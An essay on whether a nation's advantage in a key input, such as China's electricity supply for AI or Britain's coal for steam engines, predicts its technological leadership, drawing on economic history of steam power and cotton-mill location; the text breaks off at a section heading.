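# Why technical advantages often fail to predict which nations lead in AI

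## What the argument from technical advantage assumes

The argument from technical advantage is that the nation best supplied with what a technology needs most will lead the industry built on it. A current example is the argument that China will lead in artificial intelligence (AI) because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. People have reasoned the same way about coal for steam engines, waterfalls for electric factories and, since 2017, data and computing power for AI.

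Electricity comes into the AI version because companies train and run AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and the chips and their cooling use a great deal of power. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, report several forms of the claim from American technology leaders. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds supercomputers for AI, has called electricity the key constraint on AI's growth and predicted that China will far outstrip everyone else in computing power. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has warned of an "electron gap" with China. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, as its *Seizing the AI opportunity* coupled the warning with a request that the US government help build 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. Xie (2026), an economist in Shanghai, makes the simplest version of the argument in *US-China AI war boils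 down to a contest over electricity*. He argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so providers will soon compete on cost. Since he takes electricity to be their main cost, he concludes that the contest comes down to who has the most and cheapest electricity.

The claim conflates an engineering conclusion, that running the machines is cheaper in China, with a conclusion about nations, that China will lead. Anyone can check the first by comparing electricity bills. Getting from the first to the second requires six further premises.

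1. The input is a large part of the product's cost, or a shortage of it is what limits output now.
2. Nobody can easily move the input, trade it, or bring work to it from abroad.
3. Technical progress will not sharply cut the amount of the input that the product needs.
4. The country can obtain the other things that the industry needs.
5. Earlier investment does not hold the industry somewhere else.
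6. The country's institutions allow its firms to use the advantage.

A country may still lead when one of these premises fails, but for some other reason, and its electricity was not evidence that it would lead. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the six premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 26% sure that all six hold.

### Cost share and shortage

How much a cheap input is worth depends on its cost share, the fraction of a product's total cost that goes on it. To a good approximation:

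saving in unit cost = cost share × proportional price difference

Suppose an AI service costs $100 to supply in one country, including $10 for electricity. In a rival country where electricity is half the price and everything else costs the same, the total is $95, a saving of 5%. Even free electricity would save only 10%. The 5% saving would disappear if the other $90 of inputs cost about 5.6% more in the country with cheap power. This calculation slightly understates the gain, because producers with cheap electricity will use more of it in place of other things, for instance by keeping older, less efficient chips running. If they adjust until electricity is again 10% of their spending, they save 6.7% rather than 5%.

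The argument therefore depends heavily on Xie's description of electricity as the main cost. If electricity makes up 60% of total costs, halving its price saves 30%, which few rivals could make up elsewhere. Ostrovsky (2026) disagrees in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, saying that energy costs are small relative to hardware costs and that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Ostrovsky's judgement is the safer one to rely on because Ostrovsky was writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware and power of individual data centres.

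The cost-share rule works only while buyers can get as much of the input as they want at the going price. If a data centre has all its chips installed but a fifth less power than it needs, its output falls by close to a fifth, because a chip without power computes nothing. Under the cost-share rule, the loss would be only about 2% if electricity makes up 10% of cost. Electricity is then the binding constraint, meaning that its shortage limits current output and more of any other input adds little.

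Hulten's theorem, published in 1978, holds that when one industry's productivity changes, national output changes by that amount times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) showed that this is only a first approximation, and a poor one for large shocks. Electricity production and Walmart each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage, which few people would believe. When buyers have no good substitute for an input, scarcity drives up its share of spending, and each further loss hurts more than the last. Allowing for this effect raised the estimated loss of world output in the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61%. Baqaee and Farhi also find that where substitutes are poor, gains count for less than equal losses. A power shortage in the United States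 could therefore matter a good deal even if a power surplus in China mattered little.

Li (2026), in *who has the ticket to the finals of the AI race*, writing for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, puts the argument in this stronger form. A barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows, and electricity may be the short stave that keeps the United States from making full use of its better chips and models. There is evidence of a real shortage. According to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*, nearly half of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and the bottleneck is power hardware such as transformers. (It follows that the scarce thing is the equipment for delivering electricity to a site, which a country's total generation does not measure.)

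But if the scarcest input limits output, that applies to China as well as the United States. Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced American chips, and if chips are China's scarcest input, extra electricity adds little to Chinese AI. Shortages also end, and they end sooner when the scarce input is a small part of total cost. If power is 10% of a firm's costs, paying double for it raises total costs by only 10%, so the firm has good reason to pay. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days.

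### Moving the work and using less of the input

Xie notes that sending electricity from China's western deserts to the industrial east can easily double its cost. Moving computation costs far less, and China's policy takes advantage of the difference. Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026) explains that under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, companies train models and store data in the west, where building and running a data centre costs 50–70% of what it does in the east. They keep services that must respond immediately near their users.

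That is good evidence that cheap power attracts data centres, but it counts against the premise that nobody can bring work in from abroad. If a firm in Shanghai can send a training run to Inner Mongolia, a foreign firm can in principle do the same wherever the law allows it. The country with the cheap power then hosts the machines, while the foreign firm owns the models and keeps the profits. Trade can also remove an advantage more directly. *The Evolution of Competitive or Comparative Advantage* (Nelson, 1996), a preliminary report on seven high-technology industries in the United States, Japan and western Europe, describes how American chemical firms gained in the 1930s when the industry switched from coal to petroleum, which America had in plenty, as its raw material. Cheap oil shipping then eliminated the advantage.

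Improvements in efficiency have sometimes offset the growth in computing's demand for power, but not always. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, reports that the electricity demand of American data centres grew by 24% between 2005 and 2010, then levelled off at under 2% of national consumption until 2015, largely because computing and cooling became more efficient. A forecast that extended the earlier growth beyond 2010 would have been far too high. Efficiency is still improving fast. S&P Global reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, promises ten times the performance per watt from its new Rubin generation, although each chip draws about twice as much power as its predecessor. Ostrovsky finds that growth in the size of models has more than offset such savings, and that the power needs of data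 centres have been roughly doubling every year.

These facts affect the two forms of the argument differently. The binding-constraint form depends on total demand, which has kept rising. The cost form depends on the cost of electricity relative to hardware per unit of computing, and if both fall at the same pace, electricity's share of the cost stays the same.

### Four meanings of "lead"

A country can lead in a technology by having the best version, producing the most, using it most widely, or earning the most from it. One country may do all four, but different countries often lead on different measures, so a forecast that doesn't specify a measure is hard to test. For example, the American company RCA was mainly responsible for developing colour television, but American manufacturers did not earn most of the profits.

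A cheap input most directly helps a country produce the most. Musk's forecast is about this kind of lead, in the quantity of computing power. Xie's argument also implies a lead in output. If he is right that AI models are becoming a commodity like steel or aluminium, the country with the lowest costs would sell a great deal, but competition would limit its margin to about the size of its cost advantage, and customers everywhere would benefit from the low price. That country could produce the most without earning very much or having the best models.

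Wide use matters especially for a general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, which keeps improving, finds uses in most sectors and prompts further inventions. Most of the gain from such a technology may come from the industries that adopt it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further and argues that its diffusion through the economy decides which great power gets ahead. A country that imports the machines can still do well by that measure.

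### Incumbency, complementary assets and institutions

People who make the argument tend to leave out the last three premises on the list, perhaps because none of them concerns the technology itself.

Incumbency is the advantage a place or firm has because the industry is already there. Its suppliers, skilled workers and customers are nearby, and its costs have fallen with experience. Its plants are also already paid for, and an owner will keep an old plant open as long as revenue covers its running costs, even if a new one elsewhere would be cheaper overall. In most of Nelson's seven industries, the countries that had strong firms when rapid growth began still had them when the technology matured. Most of the big shifts came when a radically new technology made the leaders' skills obsolete, and even then a country sometimes kept its lead after its leading firms lost theirs. IBM had dominated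 computing, but it let newcomers, largely American, take the new markets that integrated circuits and microprocessors opened up.

Complementary assets are the other things needed to turn a technology into a successful industry, such as manufacturing, finance, skills, distribution and customers. The economist David Teece set out the theory in a 1986 paper. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, opens by asking why being technically progressive may not be enough for a nation to reap the benefits. Teece's answer begins with how easily others can copy an invention. If patents or secrecy protect it well, the inventor has time to build or buy the complementary assets, but such protection is usually weak. Early on, rivals compete over design, and complementary assets matter little. Once one design wins, competition turns to price and volume, and profits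 go to whoever controls the complementary assets that are hard to get.

Some assets are generic, like the equipment in a running-shoe factory, and an inventor can hire them. Others are specialised to the product, and a supplier will hesitate to build them for an invention that may fail. Teece calls an asset cospecialised when it and the product depend on each other, as container ships and the ports equipped to unload them do.

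His main example is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Godfrey Hounsfield developed it at the British firm EMI, which introduced it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training and servicing, a need that EMI was slow to recognize and could not meet. General Electric and another American firm, Technicare, had the service staff and the reputation with hospitals, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. A year later the US government began to require approval for such purchases, which shrank the market for everyone. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, while EMI's scanner business was collapsing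 and the company had to accept a rescue by another firm.

Better management might have saved EMI, and Teece thinks it could have found a partner such as Siemens. So the case shows that having the best technology is not enough, but it is weaker evidence of how often the best technology fails. Teece's extension of the theory to nations has a mixed record. He warned that the United States was unlikely to succeed for long by designing products that other countries manufactured, because the profits would go to the low-cost manufacturers. But Nvidia, which designs chips that a Taiwanese company makes, has become one of the most profitable companies in the world. Evidently a nation does not need every complementary asset at home if its own part is hard to copy and others will supply the rest.

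Teece's theory would also be compatible with the electricity argument if sites with ample power were the one asset that nobody could get quickly, because their owners could then take a large share of AI's profits. But electricity itself looks more like a generic asset, which many suppliers can sell and any industry can use.

Institutions are the laws, regulators, capital markets, schools and standards bodies that shape who may build, fund and use a technology. Nelson found that they explained more of the differences between countries than natural resources or input prices did. British inventors made the early breakthroughs in synthetic dyes, but German companies took the market. Britain had enough coal, the main raw material, but Germany had universities that trained large numbers of chemists, and its firms took the risk of setting up the first industrial research laboratories to employ them.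 OpenAI also points to institutions when it says that a "regulatory chokehold" prevents the United States from building new energy capacity. If that is right, part of the Chinese advantage comes from permits, and a change of law could narrow it.

### What counts as a misprediction

An argument from technical advantage has mispredicted when the country had the advantage, the argument implied that it would lead in a stated sense within a stated period, and another country led in that sense instead. A forecast that failed because it overestimated a country's coal does not count, since it did not test whether the advantage leads to leadership. A forecast is open until its date arrives, and the one about China's electricity was still open in December 2026. An argument can also predict the right country for the wrong reason, as the electricity argument would have if China came to lead in AI because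 of its engineers.

Older technologies often have no written forecast to score, so the best available test is to ask what the argument would have implied from facts known at the time. This test is weaker because the historian already knows the outcome and can unintentionally choose the input that makes the argument look wrong.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Writers on technology and industry like surprises, so the cases that reach the textbooks are mostly failures. Teece lists innovators who won as well as those who lost, but he says he focuses on the losers and the followers who beat them, so his examples don't show how often the technically strongest firm wins. Nelson's comparison has less of this problem because he and his colleagues did not pick only industries where the leader had fallen. But it is biased in another way, because only one of its seven industries, chemicals,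 relied heavily on natural resources. His finding that resources and input prices seldom mattered much may be right for software and medical devices but wrong for aluminium. Electricity is a large part of the cost of making aluminium, and companies built their smelters beside cheap hydropower, much as the argument from technical advantage implies they would.

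## Coal and the steam engine, 1700 to 1900

The steam engine is the strongest case for predicting national leadership from technical advantage. Early engines burned huge amounts of coal, which was very cheap on the British coalfields, and British engineers developed the engine and were the first to use it on a large scale. Someone in 1720 could have predicted Britain's lead from the price of coal alone. The advantage lasted a little over a century and shrank as engineers learned to get the same power from a fraction of the fuel.

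### Why the engine paid in Britain

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2010), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that the steam engine was British because only Britain had the prices that made it profitable. The underlying science, he notes, came from all over Europe. Galileo suspected that air had weight, and his secretary Torricelli weighed it. Otto von Guericke showed that the atmosphere would push a piston into a cylinder once he had pumped the air out. In 1675 Denis Papin replaced the pump by filling the cylinder with steam and condensing it. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 used this effect to work a pump. A squirt of cold water condensed the steam in a cylinder, and the atmosphere drove the piston down, tipping a beam that raised the pump at its other end.

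Developing a reliable steam engine took years of costly work, which was worth doing only where the engine would have many buyers. Its main use was draining mines, and Britain had the largest mining industry in Europe because it mined so much coal. Coal mines, the engine's best customers, could afford its heavy fuel use because they could burn refuse coal that nobody would buy.

Allen fits the engine into a wider account of British prices. By the eighteenth century, labourers in north-western Europe earned about four times what it cost to keep a family at bare subsistence, while those in Florence, Delhi and Beijing earned roughly the subsistence amount. British wages were also high relative to the costs of equipment and, above all, energy. Allen compares energy costs in six cities in the early 1700s. Newcastle, beside the mines, had the cheapest energy, and Beijing had the most expensive,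 followed closely by Paris. London and Amsterdam were in the middle and paid almost the same, because shipping Newcastle coal to either city cost about the same. The large advantage in energy costs therefore belonged to the coalfields.

A machine that saves labour but burns coal cuts costs only where the labour it saves costs more than the coal it burns. Suppose a machine saves ten hours of labour and burns 100 pounds of coal, leaving aside the price of the machine. Where labour costs 3 pence an hour and coal 0.1 pence a pound, it saves 30 pence of labour and burns 10 pence of coal. Where labour costs 2 pence and coal 0.4 pence, it saves 20 pence of labour and burns 40 pence of coal, so an owner there has no reason to use it. Allen applies the same logic to cotton spinning, where the main expense was equipment rather than fuel. Britain had over 20,000 spinning jennies in 1787, while France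 had 900 in 1790.

In Allen's scheme, the first version of such a machine barely covers its costs even at British prices. Engineers then spend decades reducing its use of every input, including those that are cheap in Britain. Eventually it reaches what Allen calls the tipping point, where it becomes profitable at foreign prices too. Foreigners then adopt the latest version and skip the earlier ones.

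Cheap coal was itself partly a result of economic growth. London grew from about 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700, and as it grew, firewood and charcoal had to come from further away. By 1580 charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same energy. That was enough to make people redesign their hearths and workshops to burn coal, the dirtier fuel, and demand from the rich and growing city created a large coal trade.

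### The dispute over wages and skills

Allen's account has two parts, expensive labour and cheap coal, and critics have mostly attacked the first. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) observe in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* that within England the low-wage north industrialised while the high-wage textile districts of the south declined. They tested this across England's 41 counties by trying to predict the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 from wages in the 1760s, access to markets, and the supply of mechanical skill before the factories came. To measure skill, they counted the mechanics and toolmakers among men aged 60 and over in the 1851 census, most of whom had been apprentices in the 1790s.

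These three factors explained 70% of the variation between counties. A county with 1% more skilled men had about 2% more of its male workers in textiles, and one with 1% higher wages had about 6% fewer. Closeness to coal did not predict textile employment. Because new mills might have attracted the skilled men, a second test used only the variation in skill traceable to the mid-eighteenth-century cost of becoming an apprentice watchmaker, and the results barely changed.

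The coal result is less damaging to Allen than it looks, since early textile machines needed little power and most of them ran on water. Kelly and colleagues also object to his account of the steam engine itself, pointing out that Britain had the metalworkers to build it. Newcomen could not get his engine to pump properly until craftsmen near Birmingham helped him. James Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its flimsy, ill-fitting cylinder held him up until he moved to Matthew Boulton's Birmingham works in 1774. France had gifted inventors and was ahead of Britain in the theory of machinery, but it had far fewer people who could make accurate parts. Mokyr credits British apprenticeship, through which most of these skills passed from one generation to the next.

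Coal mattered a great deal in this version too, but as a source of heat. The metal trades of Birmingham, Sheffield and south Lancashire grew up where there was coal suitable for forging iron, making steel or smelting brass, and after several centuries they had a workforce that nobody could quickly reproduce. French governments tried repeatedly in the eighteenth century to copy British steelmaking and failed. Skill was a complementary asset, as defined in the previous section, and Britain had it partly because it had been burning coal for so long. Someone reasoning from coal alone would have correctly picked Britain without knowing that coal helped most by building up this skill.

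Allen defended the high-wage account in an earlier exchange with the historian Jane Humphries, who held that factories arose to exploit cheap women and children. In Allen (2013), *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, he reports that men, women and children in British cotton mills in the 1830s all earned 40–45% more in real terms than their counterparts in France. He also calculates the return a woman would have earned from buying a spinning jenny, had the machine existed at various dates. It would have been below 3% a year before 1700, about 20% in 1700 and about 33% by mid-century, as spinners' earnings rose. He reckons that buyers needed about 15%, which would explain why nobody invented the machine a century earlier.

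These figures partly answer the county study, because the two sides are making different comparisons. Labour in northern England could be cheap by English standards and still expensive by Italian standards. Between 1700 and 1760, building labourers there earned only about half as much as Londoners, but about 50% more than subsistence, while northern Italians earned no more than subsistence.

Allen's argument from high wages is harder to defend for France. Kelly and colleagues say that English labourers did more work in a day, so unskilled labour was no cheaper in France after adjusting for output. Some of Allen's own evidence supports this. He cites research that found British working-class men averaged about 172 cm in the late eighteenth century, when French soldiers averaged under 164 cm, and he adds that the British were unusually literate. Taller, better-fed and better-schooled workers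 probably did more work for their higher wages. The importance of high wages therefore remains in dispute. They matter much less in explaining the pumping engine, because a mine could run one cheaply on coal it could not sell.

### How the engine came to need less coal

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives the following figures for the coal a steam engine burned to deliver one horsepower for an hour.

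| Type of engine | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, before Watt | 30 lb |
| Watt's engine | 12.5 lb |
| High pressure, mid-19th century | 5 lb |
| Very high pressure, early 20th century | 2 lb |

The paper gives the unit as pounds per horsepower per year, which must be a mistake. At 30 pounds per horsepower-hour, an engine running 3,000 hours a year would burn about 40 tons per horsepower. Allen's figures, which cover only pumping engines, are explicitly per horsepower-hour and fall from 44 pounds in 1727 to 3 pounds in 1847.

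The last big fuel savings before 1850 came from raising the pressure of the steam, which engineers first did in Cornwall. Cornwall's tin mines needed pumping as badly as coal mines did, but coal was very expensive there, so each pound of coal saved was worth more. Arthur Woolf introduced high-pressure engines in Cornwall in the early nineteenth century. In Manchester, where coal was cheap, the money cost of steam power hardly fell between 1800 and the late 1830s. Mill owners there had less to gain from saving coal, and high pressure required much stronger boilers than the usual ones, which engineers riveted together from small iron plates and sometimes sealed with oatmeal or dung. High-pressure engines became worthwhile in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

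Cornwall, which was short of coal, did more than any other part of Britain to reduce the need for it. It could do this because it had the engines, the mines and access to British engineers. Anyone forecasting from an input advantage should expect something similar, since the people who pay most for a scarce input have the strongest reason to find ways to need less of it.

British engineers built better steam engines, which hurt Britain's relative position. In the example above, if the machine comes to need 25 pounds of coal instead of 100, the country with expensive coal spends 10 pence on coal to save 20 pence of labour, so the machine is now worth using there too. Allen says of Britain that the improvement "destroyed the country's competitive advantage", and that once engines used 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the price of coal no longer affected whether an engine was worth having.

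More efficient steam engines did not necessarily make coal less important to countries, because total engine power also grew. According to Crafts, Britain's steam engines had about 160,000 horsepower in 1830 and 9.7 million in 1907, about sixty times as much. Over the same period, the coal needed per horsepower-hour fell to roughly a sixth. If engines ran for the same number of hours in both years, they burned about ten times as much coal in 1907.

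### The long wait for steam to raise productivity

Water wheels supplied more of Britain's power than steam engines did until about 1830. In 1800 water supplied 120,000 horsepower and steam 35,000. By about 1830 each supplied around 160,000, and by 1870 steam supplied 2.06 million and water 230,000.

Crafts estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. His method, growth accounting, breaks that growth into contributions from different sources. Steam makes two contributions:

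steam's contribution = (income share of steam capital × growth of steam horsepower per worker) + annual saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP

The first part measures the effect of giving each worker more steam power, and the second measures the effect of improving the engines. From 1870 to 1910, the owners of steam engines received about 2.2% of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, so the first part is about 0.09% a year. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. For the 9.7 million horsepower in use at the end of the period, that is a saving of nearly £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP, so the second part is about 0.05% a year over the forty years. The total is 0.14% a year. Crafts made similar calculations for railways, which ran entirely on steam.

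| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam had its main effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt patented his engine in 1769. Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam accounted for only about a fifteenth of that growth. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) puts steam's peak contribution at 0.41% a year, slightly above Crafts's earlier estimate, and attributes the slow spread of steam to the coal consumption of low-pressure engines. Electricity took about 40 years from the first commercial power stations to have its main effect.

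The method leaves out indirect benefits, such as steadier engines allowing factories to concentrate in cities later in the century. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 and larger afterwards, so including them would make the delay look longer. The method also does not estimate how much slower growth would have been without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else.

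British industry was already growing in the late eighteenth century, when steam contributed almost nothing to national productivity. Cheap coal explains well why British engineers had the steam engine first, but much less well why Britain was the first industrial country. Someone who predicted in 1770 that steam would make Britain the leading industrial country would have been right about the country, but steam was not the main reason for its lead over the next sixty years.

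### Coal and the growth of cities

By the nineteenth century coal was shaping where people lived and worked. In *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014) measured this effect using the populations of European cities, because figures for regional output don't go back far enough. The published version of their study covers 2,180 cities between 1300 and 1900, according to the Economics Observatory website.

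They asked whether cities near coalfields began to grow faster than other cities once the new coal-burning technologies arrived. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(population) = city effect + year effect + β × log(closeness to coal) × (1 after 1750, 0 before) + controls

The city effect removes permanent differences, such as London's status as a capital, and the year effect removes the general growth of cities. The controls cover access to coasts and rivers, how well the land suited various crops, and anything that affected a whole country in a given period, such as its government. β then measures the extra growth that came with being closer to coal after 1750.

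But investors might have opened mines because a growing city was nearby, in which case the city would explain the coalfield. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore predicted each city's closeness to coal from its closeness to Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal, and used only the predicted closeness in their analysis. These rocks formed hundreds of millions of years before cities existed, so cities can't have caused them. This method, called instrumental variables, uses an outside factor to isolate one direction of cause and effect.

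In "Coal and the European Industrial Revolution", Fernihough and O'Rourke found that coal had no effect on city size before 1750 and a strong effect afterwards. The effect appeared later outside the United Kingdom, as one would expect if the technology spread from there. They calculate that coal-using technologies account for about 60% of the growth of Europe's cities between 1750 and 1900.

The finding that cities near coal pulled ahead is much more secure than the 60% figure. Comparing cities shows how much faster those near coal grew, but some of their new residents may have come from places that would otherwise have grown, which would not be a gain for Europe as a whole. The percentage also depends on a choice of scale. The working paper measures closeness as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres. It then estimates each city's size without coal by removing the whole coal term,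 which treats every city as though it were 10,000 kilometres from a coalfield. If the paper had used 1,000 instead of 10,000, the amount removed for a city 100 kilometres from coal would have been half as large, while the estimate of β would have stayed the same.

Gregory Clark and David Jacks reached a far smaller figure in 2007 when they estimated what Britain would have lost without coal. Fernihough and O'Rourke describe the calculation, in which Europe has no coal and Britain imports enough Baltic timber to provide the same energy. Even in the 1860s, the extra cost would have been at most 4% of GDP, less than two years' growth at the time. Clark and Jacks also thought that England would not necessarily have grown much more slowly if the coal had been in Ireland or elsewhere in north-western Europe.

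The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Clark and Jacks estimate what a nation would pay for the next best fuel, while Fernihough and O'Rourke estimate how much people gathered near coal. Both effects can be real. If firms can save a few per cent by moving to a coalfield, many will move, and others will follow to be near suppliers and customers. A small cost difference can therefore shift a lot of industry without making the whole economy much richer.

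The two studies also differ over how easily buyers could have replaced coal. Clark and Jacks's figure is low because, in their estimate, timber replaces coal at a tolerable price. That is plausible for 1800, when British coal output provided as much energy as 15 million acres of woodland, according to the historian E. A. Wrigley. By the 1820s it was equivalent to a forest the size of the whole island. Baltic supplies would have been under strain by the 1860s, and after that the 4% figure is less reliable because timber prices would have risen as Britain bought more. Clark and Jacks reply that the mechanisation of textiles was well under way by the 1820s and 1830s, before energy could have become a serious constraint.

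Fuel's small share of costs in particular industries should be interpreted with similar care. Mokyr estimated that coal cost 100–150% more in Ireland than in Britain, but that fuel was at most 4% of costs outside the metal trades. He concluded that expensive coal raised Irish costs by at most 10%, that lower wages should have more than offset this, and that something else held Ireland back. This application of the cost-share rule is persuasive for most trades. But fuel's share of costs can be low because fuel is plentiful. Between 1875 and 1884 the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, yet coal was a minor expense because it was so cheap.

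Industry had less need to be near coal by the end of the nineteenth century, because railways had made coal cheaper to move and furnaces used less of it. Around 1890 it became cheaper to carry coke, a purified form of coal, to the iron ore of Lorraine than to carry the ore to the coalfields of the Ruhr. Coal smoke had also become a disadvantage for the British cities that burned the most coal. The economist Walker Hanlon, whose work the Economics Observatory cites, found that heavy industrial use of coal slowed employment growth in British cities between 1851 and 1911.

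### What happened to the coal regions

In the twentieth century, coal became a disadvantage. In *Fickle Fossils*, Fritzsche and Wolf (2025) followed regions of Belgium, France, West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom from 1900 to 2015. Until the Second World War, coal regions had higher output per person than other regions. They fell behind from the 1960s and had not caught up by 2015. Using Carboniferous rock in much the same way as Fernihough and O'Rourke, Fritzsche and Wolf estimate that coal regions grew 20% less than others after 1960.

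The immediate cause of the coal regions' shortfall was cheap oil, which arrived from North Africa and the Middle East from the late 1950s and put miners out of work while western Europe as a whole was growing very fast. Fritzsche and Wolf attribute up to 40% of the shortfall to this shock. It is harder to explain why the regions were still behind fifty years later, and they point to education. Coal regions had fewer people with degrees or other qualifications beyond secondary school, and this gap accounts for about 90% of the effect of coal on their incomes today.

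Coal regions that already had a dense network of towns before industrialisation adjusted much better when the mines closed than those where coal had created the towns. Fritzsche and Wolf think the older places had a wider range of trades and more skilled and enterprising people, who could attract new industries. Coal had brought people and firms to the newer towns, and they had much less reason to stay once other places had cheaper energy.

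## Water power, coal and the location of British cotton mills, 1780 to 1838

In 1838 steam engines supplied about 54% of the power in British cotton mills, and water wheels supplied the rest. Carrying coal ten miles over land could double its price, which gave mill owners a reason to build where coal was cheap. But the price of coal only partly predicts where the mills were. Lancashire had the cheapest coal in the country and over 60% of the mills, while Durham and Northumberland had coal almost as cheap and very few mills. Steam engines also tended to be in places with good rivers.

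Cotton is a good industry for studying this because it was large and unusually concentrated. It provided half of Britain's merchandise exports in 1831. In 1850 Britain had 69% of the world's cotton spindles, and Lancashire had 66% of Britain's. Crafts and Wolf (2013), in *The Location of the UK Cotton Textiles Industry in 1838*, tested the usual explanations for the industry's location against factory inspectors' returns from that year, which listed 1,823 cotton mills. They divided the United Kingdom, which then included all of Ireland, into 117 counties and 31 districts of Lancashire. Ninety-two of these 148 places had no cotton mill, including ten of the Lancashire districts.

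### When a mill would move

In Crafts and Wolf's model, each mill owner compares the profit available in every place and picks the best. In simplified form:

profit in a place = (market access × a factor that shrinks as running costs rise) − fixed costs

Market access measures how close a place is to other people and businesses. Because the effects of market access and cheap coal multiply, cheap coal is worth more in a place with good market access than in a remote one.

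An owner who already has a mill faces a different choice from a newcomer, because part of what he spent on the old site is a sunk cost. A water wheel built to fit one stream has little or no resale value. Crafts and Wolf compare profits in a single period, but the same reasoning applies over the life of a mill. The owner should move only if:

yearly gain in operating profit, added up over the mill's life > sunk cost lost by leaving

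Here is an example with invented numbers. A mill beside a stream could save £400 a year by moving to a coalfield. A new mill would cost £10,000 and selling parts of the old one would bring in £4,000, so moving would cost the owner £6,000. If the new mill would last 20 years and he could earn 5% a year on his money elsewhere, the savings are worth only about £5,000 to him today, so he should stay. He should move only if he would save more than about £480 a year. A newcomer who has to pay £10,000 wherever he builds should choose the coalfield even if it saves him only £1 a year.

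The owner could also stay and buy a steam engine. Quarry Bank Mill, near Manchester, installed its first engines in 1810 to help its water wheels and keep working when water was short. Some decades later, at the same site, it ran almost entirely on steam. The mill's weirs and channels were still useful, since steam engines need water for their boilers and for condensing the steam.

### What predicted the location of mills

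Crafts and Wolf compared places within the same broad region to estimate how the number and size of mills varied with local characteristics. They measured market access by the population of Britain and Ireland in 1801, giving more weight to people who lived nearer. The table gives the percentage change associated with a 1% increase in each characteristic. An asterisk marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

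| Characteristic of the place | Number of mills | Workers per mill |
|---|---|---|
| Price of coal | −0.4* | −1.6 |
| Dependable river flow | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Ruggedness of the land | +0.9 | +0.1* |
| Textile patents up to 1815 | +0.7 | 0.0* |
| Distance from major ports | −1.8* | −5.2 |
| Market access | +4.6 | −2.7 |

Rugged land was poor for farming, which had pushed people into textile work long before there were factories. Crafts and Wolf found no evidence for the traditional belief that Lancashire's damp air gave it an advantage by keeping cotton fibres from breaking. Cotton spinning needs a relative humidity of about 50–54%, and even the driest place in their data had over 83%.

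Expensive coal had little measurable effect on the number of mills but strongly reduced their size. Crafts and Wolf conclude that it limited the cotton industry's growth in a place but did not prevent it from starting there. This probably understates the importance of coal. The estimate for the number of mills is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of 1.7% for each 1% rise in the price of coal. When Crafts and Wolf treated Lancashire as a single county, the fall was 2.8% and statistically clear, though that version seems to omit the controls for region and so also reflects the contrast between the coal-rich north and the south. The result for mill size is also hard to interpret. They counted the 92 places with no mills as having zero workers per mill, so the estimate partly measures whether a place had any cotton industry. They also report that places that had lost their cotton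 mills by 1838 tended to have expensive coal.

Cotton mills almost always needed cheap power, from either coal or water. Only 20 of the 1,823 mills stood in places where coal cost more than average and rivers were weaker than average. Berkshire, Buckinghamshire and Bedfordshire were near London's port and population, but they had expensive coal, weak rivers and no cotton mills. Cheap power alone was far from enough, though. Much of Scotland had better water power than Lancashire but no mills.

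Crafts and Wolf calculate that a 1.6% improvement in market access would offset a 10% rise in the price of coal. Their estimated elasticities for employment (−1.05 for coal and 4.77 for market access) imply that the improvement would need to be about 2%. Both figures make coal look less important than it was, because coal prices varied more between places than market access did. Coal cost 2.7 times as much in the average place as in Manchester, while Manchester's market access was about 50% better than average.

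A more informative test is to give a Lancashire town the average value of one characteristic and see how many cotton workers the model then predicts.

| | Manchester | Preston |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction with actual characteristics | 30,645 | 10,021 |
| With average coal price | 10,790 | 5,012 |
| With average market access | 4,073 | 3,890 |

Market access still matters more than coal in both towns, but not several times more. Anyone forecasting the industry's location from either factor alone would have missed a large part of the explanation.

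### Steam engines beside rivers

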